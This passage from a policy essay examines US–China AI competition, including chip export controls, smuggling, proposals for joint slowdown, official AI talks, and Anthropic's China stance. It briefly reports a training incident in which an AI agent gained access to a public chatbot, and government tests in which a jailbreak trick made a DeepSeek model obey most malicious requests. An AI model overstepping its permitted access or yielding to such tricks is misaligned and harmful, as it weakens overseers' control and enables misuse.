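Advocates of denial are most troubled by the explanation that ideas spread, because even a perfect ban on chips would then leave Chinese models fairly close behind. If the explanation is smuggling and rentals, better enforcement would lengthen the American lead. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC forecast from late November that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap through 2027. The article also acknowledges that training frontier models in China "faces challenges", and a state newspaper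 has little reason to exaggerate the effect of American sanctions.

The size of a lead also limits what a country can do with it. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead large enough to allow a six-month pause at a critical moment. Such a pause would use up a quarter to a half of the one-to-two-year lead Alexander describes, and nearly all of a seven-month lead.

### Whether developers spend the lead on safety

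In 2026 there was more evidence that leading American companies will sometimes give up time, which sceptics of Aschenbrenner's plan had doubted. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a competitive cost, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks.

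It is less clear that a lead over China affected OpenAI's decision to pause. TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got access to a public chatbot during training. The company might have stopped after those incidents whatever the state of Chinese AI. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then called for limits that all developers would commit to, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

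Competition among American companies is a weakness in the safety case that gets too little attention. Several companies share the national lead, and the first may be only weeks ahead of the second. Chip controls on China don't ease the pressure between them. If OpenAI fears losing customers to Anthropic, it can't afford a long pause even if the best Chinese model is two years behind. A two-year national lead would give the government time to impose a slowdown on all of the American companies, but Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

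The measures and policy documents often combined two separate positions, denying chips to China and speeding up American AI developers. The GAIN AI Act proposed giving those developers priority access to chips, and the H200 rule protects their orders from delay. OpenAI's policy document pairs controls on China with a call to build more data centres in the United States, partly to keep up with Chinese investment. None of the main chip provisions before Congress would have required an American company to use any of the resulting lead for safety.

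A supporter of denying chips to China can fairly reply that a lead creates an option that a later government may use. For example, a Congress that becomes worried about AI in 2028 can do more with a two-year lead than with a two-month one. This argument is reasonable as long as getting the lead doesn't itself make AI development faster or more hostile.

### Smuggling and evasion

Export controls slow China less when it can evade them. As Alexander describes it, China's strategy is to accept being behind for about ten years while it builds up its own chip industry, and to use smuggled chips and stolen research to stay only one to two years behind instead of four or five.

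The number of chips smuggled into China is uncertain. Huang told House members on 1 December that smugglers had diverted some American AI chips there, which he had previously denied. The Business Times reported that he had conceded this about Nvidia's chips. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who was in the room, said Huang had not specifically said the chips were Nvidia's. In his written statement, Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

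The Megaspeed case suggests enforcement was also slow. According to *The New York Times*, Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after the scandal. It says it followed proper procedure.

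Export controls can hinder large training runs even if some chips are smuggled, though smuggling is sometimes presented as proof that controls are useless. People smuggle goods that are scarce, and smuggled chips cost more, arrive without support and are hard to gather in the tens of thousands that a leading training run needs. Renting under the new rule has a similar limit. A Chinese company could perhaps stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of several separate data centres. That would be enough for small experiments or for serving customers, but a large training run needs its chips to work together, and the rule adds up the capacity of linked sites.

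For anyone worried about AI, one advantage of renting out chips over exporting them is that the operator can cut off a tenant who breaks the rules, but has no such control over chips exported to China. Banning most rentals gives up that control and may push Chinese developers towards smuggled or domestic chips that American officials cannot see.

### Huawei's home market

Nvidia mainly argues that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gains the money and experience to improve its chips and eventually sell them abroad. Huang has described China's AI market as worth $50 billion and "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He has a financial interest in this argument, but Carrick Flynn, who wasn't selling chips, gave a similar warning at CSET in 2020.

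Flynn's answer was to restrict chipmaking equipment, since a protected market gives Huawei customers but not advanced factories. That arguably makes the MATCH Act more important than the bills that get more attention. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that equipment controls were crucial to keeping America's technological edge, even though his administration had agreed to sell H200s. Selling chips while withholding the equipment to make them is close to what Khan and Flynn originally proposed.

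Beijing's behaviour in 2026 weakened Huang's argument more than anything his critics said. The United States offered Chinese companies the H200, a good chip, and the Chinese government restricted its sale. Beijing evidently prefers a domestic industry to dependence on Nvidia, at least for now, so lifting the American ban doesn't restore that dependence. Huang could answer that the 2022 controls and the abrupt H20 ban led Beijing to this preference. He may be right, in which case the controls did speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, but selling H200s now doesn't reverse that.

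The Chinese analysts in the Global Times article expected demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips. Those chips may be good enough to run models for customers long before they are good enough to train frontier models. That would suit the strategy Alexander attributes to Beijing: lag on models, but win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. An American lead in frontier models does little to prevent that kind of deployment, and a safety advocate who cares mainly about superintelligence may not mind it.

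### Trust and bargaining power

Critics within the safety community also worry that controls convince Beijing of American hostility and so make an agreement harder. On 19 November 2026, the day the rental rule took effect, Xi asked Trump for cooperation on keeping AI under human control. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the worry, since the controls had not ended talks. But agreeing to talk commits Beijing to little, and it might want talks partly to get the controls lifted. An agreement with inspections would require much more trust than a summit does.

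The reversals may have done more harm than the controls. In 2025 the administration banned a chip, allowed it three months later in return for a share of the revenue, then cleared a better chip on similar terms. An official in Beijing could conclude that American limits are negotiable, and that a promise to keep or relax them might not last. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the controls more stable by giving Congress a veto over sales. It would also make them harder to trade away, because a president could no longer promise Xi sales that Congress might block.

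Chip export controls also burden people in other countries. Under the November rule, a Brazilian or Indonesian company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can get without one. A cosmopolitan might accept that burden to prevent a catastrophe but should still weigh it, and the debate in Washington hardly mentioned it.

Chips give the United States leverage only if China wants them. Marsh's argument that controls could push a reluctant Beijing to negotiate looked stronger when Chinese companies were buying every chip they could get. Now that the Chinese government itself limits purchases of the H200, offering to sell more of them gives Washington less leverage. Beijing might still be tempted by the newest chips or the tools to make them, but those are the items Congress was trying hardest to stop presidents from offering.

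## Proposals to slow AI together with China

The United States can impose chip controls on its own, but a shared slowdown needs China's consent. Its proponents have to explain what China would give up, how each country would check on the other, and why the Chinese government would sign. Their answers depend on whether China is trying to build AGI at all, which American politicians usually treat as settled.

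### A treaty, and talks between scientists

MIRI's draft treaty, which would cap training runs and ban some research, is the most demanding of these proposals. Inspectors could enforce the cap only if they knew where large collections of chips were, so both countries would have to reveal a lot about their data centres.

Advocates expect China to sign because the treaty would protect it along with everyone else. PauseAI, in an answer quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says China should want a treaty that guarantees other nations will stop too and includes "sufficient enforcement mechanisms". Because China is behind, the treaty would also remove the danger that America reaches superintelligence first. But this reasoning appeals only to a government that takes superintelligence seriously. Officials who think of AI as a useful industry would see the treaty as a ban on China catching up.

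Chinese and Western scientists have discussed AI risks in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Such meetings can show that experts on both sides recognise the same danger, but scientists can't commit their governments. Chinese researchers' statements may also mean less than Western readers hope. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous LessWrong user living in China, warned in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023) that Chinese researchers have learned which phrases please Western colleagues. A sentence about AI risk in a paper from a top Chinese university is therefore weak evidence that the country's elite is worried.

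### A joint laboratory

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued that the United States and China should build advanced AI together. They were responding to the panic in Washington over DeepSeek's R1, which matched some of the best American models. They doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, the United States should race less.

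One analogy compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has ten miles to go, should probably run. If both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose each country values dominating the other at 100, being dominated at 0 and a truce at 60. Washington then prefers a truce if its chance of winning the race is below 60%, and Beijing prefers one if Washington's chance is above 40%, so both want a truce only between those two figures. If the race also carries a 30% risk of a disaster that is worth 0 to both, and a truce avoids it, that range widens to between about 14% and 86%. A deal when one side is well ahead therefore depends largely on fear of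 losing control of AI.

Goldstein and Salib also consider whether an AI lead might compound, with each step ahead worth more than the last. They accept that a country already in front then has good reason to press on. In a tie, they think, early investment gains little because the rival can match it. This is the weakest step in their argument, because if a small lead grows by itself, the first step ahead might be the most valuable one, and each country would fear that the other was about to take it. That would make an agreement more valuable but also harder to trust.

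Under their plan, an American and a Chinese chief executive would run the laboratory together, and the two governments would share control equally and take equal shares of the profits through taxes. Both governments would receive the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would be tempted to use them before the other caught up. China would get equal access to a technology in which its companies were behind.

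To detect secret projects, the United States and China would need to be open only about their best models. Goldstein and Salib expect those models to require industrial sites too large to hide. They point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear weapons. Its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and they take this as a reason to reduce tension over Taiwan. The breakdown is also a reason to worry about any AI agreement that depends on the United States and China staying on good terms.

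The plan might end the race between the governments without slowing AI. It would work only if the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every company in both countries, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the laboratory's managers would be under pressure to move fast unless the governments also restrained those companies.

### Throttling as a bargaining chip

By October 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) recommends a tougher approach to Beijing. It argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual one. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which Washington refrains from throttling China's AI industry and Beijing agrees to slow down too.

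Their worry about second place applies to some slowdowns more than others. China would stay behind if both countries advanced at the same reduced speed, but it could catch up if both stopped at the same ceiling. Beijing would find a shared ceiling easier to accept, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

Besides restricting chips, the United States could threaten to limit how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this following, which it calls "drafting". Drafting includes distillation, theft, and reusing methods that American companies have already proved. Washington could make some of this harder, but it can't stop Chinese researchers from reading what American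 companies publish.

A threat of this kind works only if the government making it will drop it in return for a concession. US officials say export controls are not negotiable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). If they mean it, Beijing would gain nothing on chips by slowing down. In the same article, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expects Chinese officials to bring up the controls anyway, because he considers the controls the main obstacle to China's AI progress.

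China can also withhold minerals that American industry needs. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry had just threatened countermeasures over the new American rule on rented chips. Each government could respond to the other's threats with its own, and the two might end up in a trade war without discussing AI safety.

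Throttling could also weaken Washington's interest in a deal. In the example above, with a truce worth 60 and no risk of disaster, if Washington carried out its threat, its chance of winning might rise from 55% to 80%. China would then want a truce more, but Washington would no longer want one. The plan needs an American government that prefers a slowdown to victory, but Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins."

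### Slowing down without Beijing's signature

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need a deal with China to begin slowing down. Suppose that Chinese developers gain six months of progress by learning from American models, and that American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months to test it. Chinese developers would then have to wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting how much computing power American companies use would shrink their lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would eliminate the lead, because each improvement requires multiplying the computing power and China is short of chips.

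80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also argues that China needs American help to keep up. It estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, yet finds that Chinese models trail American ones by only six and a half months.

These estimates weaken the claim that any American restraint would give China the lead. But they are guesses about what Chinese developers would do in a situation they have not faced, and those developers might invent more if they had less to copy. A lead of half a year also limits how long the United States could safely slow down alone. A pause of years, let alone the decades MIRI's researchers have in mind, would still require China's participation.

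### Is China racing to AGI?

People who call China a competitor in the race to AGI may mean that the state has a crash programme to build it, that Chinese companies want to build it, or only that China wants a powerful AI industry. There is overwhelming evidence that China wants a powerful AI industry, but poor evidence that the state has a crash programme to build AGI.

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015 and aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries could use at once.

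The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, is better evidence for the other side because it says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". "Explore" is a cautious word, and the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which less strongly suggests a machine that surpasses people. Even so, the plan includes AGI among the state's official aims.

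The government's actions fit the cautious reading. Transformer finds no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project on the American model would need. Beijing has also limited purchases of H200 chips, which officials would be unlikely to do if they thought AGI was close and would decide their country's fate. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese officials say they want specialised AI systems and do not seek an all-powerful "superintelligence". Officials could say this even if it were untrue, so it adds little to the evidence from plans and spending.

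Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than the state is. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it, though they disagree with Silicon Valley, and with one another, about what it is and how to reach it. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI would need a body that acts in the physical world. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* describes the United States as ahead in large models that act on a user's behalf and China as ahead in physical AI.

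Chinese companies also have far less money for AI. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because OpenAI is the world's best-funded start-up, and Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for research out of their other businesses.

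The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* stresses the Chinese state's spending. It cites an $8.2 billion Chinese fund for machine-learning start-ups, a goal of a $100 billion AI industry by 2030, and a study that found China's total research and development spending had passed America's for the first time, at $1.03 trillion to $1.01 trillion. The research totals cover every field, not only AI. The other two figures show that China wants a large AI industry, which nobody disputes, but $8.2 billion is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres.

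Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government supports them but hasn't made AGI its main goal. That could change quickly. The state could take over the companies' chips after a breakthrough, or after deciding that the Americans were about to have one. And if Chinese developers stay six months behind by following American ones, China might get AGI soon after the United States even without racing for it.

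### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage is a "dangerous fiction". He disputes that the US and China are both racing towards a single breakthrough that would let the winner dominate permanently, though he doesn't deny that they compete. He calls the belief dangerous because it distorts reality and because, as GideonF had said of Aschenbrenner's essays, it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Transformer article that reports his argument isn't independent support, since it draws on a paper he co-wrote with the article's author.

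American companies have used the story for a long time. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer recounts, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project in 2024 had no better public evidence of a Chinese one.

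Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects people in China. In summer 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended a conference in Shanghai just as the White House released an AI plan with a race for "global dominance" in its opening line. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This single remark doesn't show that Chinese policy changed. But talk of a race could plausibly do harm by letting opponents of caution in China quote the White House to win arguments there.

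Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is well supported on the Chinese state's published aims. It is a weaker response to concerns about China's companies, or about what Beijing would do with AGI if someone else showed how to build it. If he is right that the Chinese government isn't pursuing superintelligence, it would give up little by renouncing it and might be more willing to sign a treaty. But it would also have less reason to accept inspectors in its data centres to guard against a danger that it doesn't consider urgent.

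### Doubts about Chinese commitments

In April 2023, Lao Mein argued against taking new Chinese guidelines on AI as a sign that Beijing might accept a treaty, as some people in AI safety were doing. He called the guidelines a "PR statement" that nobody in China was talking about. He argued that even if Beijing enforced every line, it would only be regulating its own companies, and he compared this to safety rules for nuclear power, which nobody would take as a promise to give up nuclear weapons. He also wrote that "China wants to win," and thought that no Chinese scientist would tell a friend in the Politburo to trust American calls for restraint while the United States was doing its best to cripple Chinese AI.

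Some readers with experience of China endorsed the post or agreed with most of it, but others complained that it contained almost no evidence. One reader who had done business there thought that many senior officials would listen to a technical argument about risk because they had trained as engineers, and that the government could act fast once it had decided. Another replied that China's domestic rules are at least some sign of willingness to cooperate. The post is more than three years old, and Chinese leaders have since talked about AI risk with an American president.

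In Trivium China's more recent and more careful *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy, says she thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a lot of regulation, but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. Her view would explain why state media could dismiss Amodei's call for pacing while Xi asked Trump for help in keeping AI under human control. It also suggests that Beijing would prefer a deal about accidents and misuse to one that capped its capabilities.

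Euronews doubts that a country about to catch up would agree to slow down. Its article *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the top American model scored only 2.7% higher than the top Chinese one in March 2026, and notes that Beijing launched its own international body for AI cooperation in July. Goldstein and Salib think a narrow gap favors an agreement, because neither country can be sure of winning. They are probably right about two countries that expect to stay level. But a country that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to put off bargaining until then.

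### Bernie Sanders and the Chinese scientists

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

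The suspicion isn't absurd, because China would gain if the United States alone stopped building data centres. But Sanders was asking for cooperation between countries, and has called for a treaty that would bind China too. Americans also have their own reasons to dislike data centres. Voters from both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres in the November midterm elections, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

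The attack shows that an American politician risked criticism by appearing with Chinese experts. Habryka had suggested in 2024 that Washington policy staff faced a similar risk. The risk seemed to shrink within months, at least for the president's own team. While critics were attacking Sanders, the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent to lead the American side.

### The official dialogue

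Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 with AI on the agenda. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Bessent had named two risks for the leaders to discuss: the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the visit with making the two countries' discussion of AI more pragmatic.

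MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (July 2026) called the planned talks an "off-ramp". It described both governments taking control of their best models. Washington was using export controls to decide which American models the public could have, and Beijing was moving to stop companies from releasing their most capable models for anyone to download. Each feared that the other would use such models for cyberattacks. These controls give officials some of the powers that a joint slowdown would need, though deciding who may use a finished model is easier than limiting what companies train in secret.

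The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to discuss pacing AI development in September, along with shared research and a common way to define urgent safety concerns. The governments held their first AI dialogue that month, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), but neither announcement mentioned a slowdown.

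Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent was due to see Vice Premier He Lifeng to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies. The Los Angeles Times judged that their earlier meetings had produced few tangible results. The table shows where the main promises stood at the end of November.

| Promise | Who announced it | What was still open |
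| --- | --- | --- |
| A regular AI dialogue | Both governments, September | Whether it would cover limits on development |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Which incidents each side would have to report |
| Shared methods for testing advanced models | Bessent, November | When sharing would start, and which models it would cover |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, November | Written terms and monitoring |
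| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, November | The content, the timing and how they would apply |

Bessent described the military promise, which sounds the most specific, in two ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a person, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Only the broader version would clearly cover a drone choosing its target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions only Xi's general wish that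 AI should stay under human control.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The promise would then achieve very little, even though a person would still be involved.

Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" was a bigger change of tone. He had long argued that regulation would help China win, but on 20 November he told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would act together. He gave no details. He also promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States. That is hard to combine with a slowdown, though a country can build data centres and still agree to limits on how developers use them.

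The two countries had made one narrow agreement before, in 2024, that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls that agreement sensible but doubts that it is a model for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development, which Beijing is far less likely to accept. It notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. The two signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of the crisis, but Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare.

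They may also draw a different lesson from that history. When the columnist in Townhall told a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had needed more than a decade after the crisis to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

A serious AI accident might spur these talks as the Cuban missile crisis spurred nuclear ones, and the incident channel exists partly for such an accident. Schaefer thinks an accident could make the Chinese government reconsider letting anyone download Chinese models. But based on how China handled Covid, she expects the government would close itself off and keep what happened secret.

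## Anthropic's China policy, from the entente strategy to pacing

Dario Amodei has argued for both an American lead in AI and a slowdown more publicly than almost anyone. He and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to build advanced AI more carefully, and its Claude models are now among the most capable in the world. Since 2024, Anthropic has supported keeping advanced chips from China. In September 2026, Amodei also asked the industry to slow down, and a slowdown would eventually require China's cooperation.

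### The entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is mostly about the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty. But he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

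The coalition would then use military superiority based on AI as a stick, and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot for countries that supported it. Amodei, like Aschenbrenner four months earlier, compared the offer to share benefits to Atoms for Peace. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

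Amodei took the strategy's name from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, which Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, then ran. The essay deliberately left most of AI's dangers aside and presented the lead as a way to protect democracy. He had not yet argued that a lead would allow more time for safety.

### Tegmark's reply and the security dilemma

Later that month Max Tegmark replied to the entente idea in *The Hopium Wars*, which warns that AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it. He argued that the AGI contest is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either builds AGI, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

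Tegmark wanted both countries to build "tool AI", meaning controllable systems for particular jobs such as medical research. Each government, for its own security, would set binding safety standards that stopped its companies from building AGI they could not control, and the two could later press other countries to follow. Neither would have to trust the other, so the plan avoids the hardest part of a treaty. But it works only if both governments believe that AGI would escape control, because a government that expects to manage the danger with some extra care still has a reason to race.

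In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His disagreement with Tegmark is therefore mainly about how hard alignment is, and much less about China.

Another criticism is that the entente strategy could create a security dilemma even if alignment is easy. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make a rival feel less safe, and the rival's response leaves both worse off. The strategy assumes that China would give in as it watched a hostile coalition gain military superiority, but China might instead act while it still could. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing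 might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies' work if it thought they were close to AGI.

Anthropic has given two answers that bear on this. First, its paper on two scenarios for 2028 describes an overwhelming American advantage in AI as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Second, it argues that an even race would be worse. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei in early 2025 how he could support export controls after years of warnings about racing, he replied that "the two things aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the two countries being equally matched. According to the 2028 paper, when Chinese developers are close behind, companies feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.

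The second answer is persuasive about American companies, but it includes no reason for Beijing to accept falling behind. Deterrence works once the United States has its lead, but Beijing might act in the years before that, while it still has the chance. Anthropic wants those years to be short, which would give Beijing less time both to adjust and to act.

### From DeepSeek to a total ban

DeepSeek's R1 model came out in January 2025, and many commentators took it as proof that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied within days that it made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects and at lower cost, but he argued that costs were falling for everyone and that companies would spend the savings on better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027,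 and thought building it would take millions of chips.

Amodei said that if China got those chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead militarily by devoting more of its talent and industry to weapons. If it did not, only America and its allies would have them, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help to build better AI. He said that he wanted to keep China's government from military dominance, not to deny its people the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

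The argument was narrower than the entente strategy. The coalition and its offer to other countries had dropped out, and chips carried nearly all the weight. Over the next year Anthropic took the same message to Washington:

- In February 2025, Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* statement said that democracies must lead in AI and called for governing the supply chain of chips.
- In March the company asked the government for stronger chip controls, a position that put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*.
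- In June Jack Clark, a co-founder, told a House committee that without strong controls the data centres for frontier training could move abroad, as the production of solar panels and batteries had. Clark (2025) also asked Congress to close the loopholes that Chinese companies were using.
- In September Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that Chinese entities majority-own.

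Tarun Chhabra, one of the former White House officials whom Transformer had linked to the 2022 controls, was speaking for Anthropic by the end of 2025. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also said the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

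Amodei's language grew harsher after Trump cleared sales of the H200. At Davos in January 2026, he called the decision a "major mistake", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay published that month, he wrote that the United States should not sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He compared trying to win by spreading American technology to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

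The essay's most important addition was to link denying China chips with developing AI more cautiously. Amodei thought it impossible to stop AI development or slow it down much, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he saw a path to a "slight moderation". If democracies kept chips from China for a few years, they would gain a buffer that they could use to build AI more carefully, and common rules could restrain the companies during that time. This is the argument for denial that appealed to safety advocates, and it is close to Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a lead.

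Amodei also wrote that people in China were the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression, and that democratic governments and AI companies might also abuse AI. A moral cosmopolitan could accept both points. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought that an "aggressively adversarial framing" would not lead to good outcomes. He also complained that Amodei caricatured people who were more worried than Amodei was and ruled out most of what they wanted done.

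### The compute figures in the 2028 paper

Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. In the first scenario, Washington tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models trail by only a few months, while China deploys them faster in its economy, army and police.

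The case for the first scenario depends on computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grew, because Nvidia's is growing very fast. Chinese developers also own, smuggle and rent American chips, so they can use more computing power than Huawei produces. A second study cited in the paper estimates that if the United States tightened access to those chips, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

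That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because Scott Alexander estimated the American advantage at ten times without any tightening, and 80,000 Hours estimated it at 16 times. The estimates count different things, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how much new controls would add.

According to the paper, the large American advantage in chips produces a lead of only several months in models because of export-control evasion and distillation. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. To distill American models, Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts and collect the models' answers. Anthropic is one of the companies whose models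 they copy, so it knows a good deal about the practice but also has a grievance.

Anthropic's evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is fairly strong, though some of it was already a year old. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The evidence supports OscarD's guess that a Chinese lead would bring more risk of accidents, but it concerns misuse more than loss of control.

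Anthropic avoids calling the contest a race because, it says, there is no finish line. But it also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and warns that the chance to lock in a lead won't last. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists this urgency first among seven assumptions it calls unfounded, and asks why a window that Amodei had placed in 2026 and 2027 now extends to 2028. The change in dates is smaller than the newsletter suggests, since the company's Paris statement had allowed for dates as late as 2030. Delay still matters for the policy, because each year without transformative AI gives Huawei another year to catch up in making chips, where Anthropic expects China to remain years behind.

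### A coalition again

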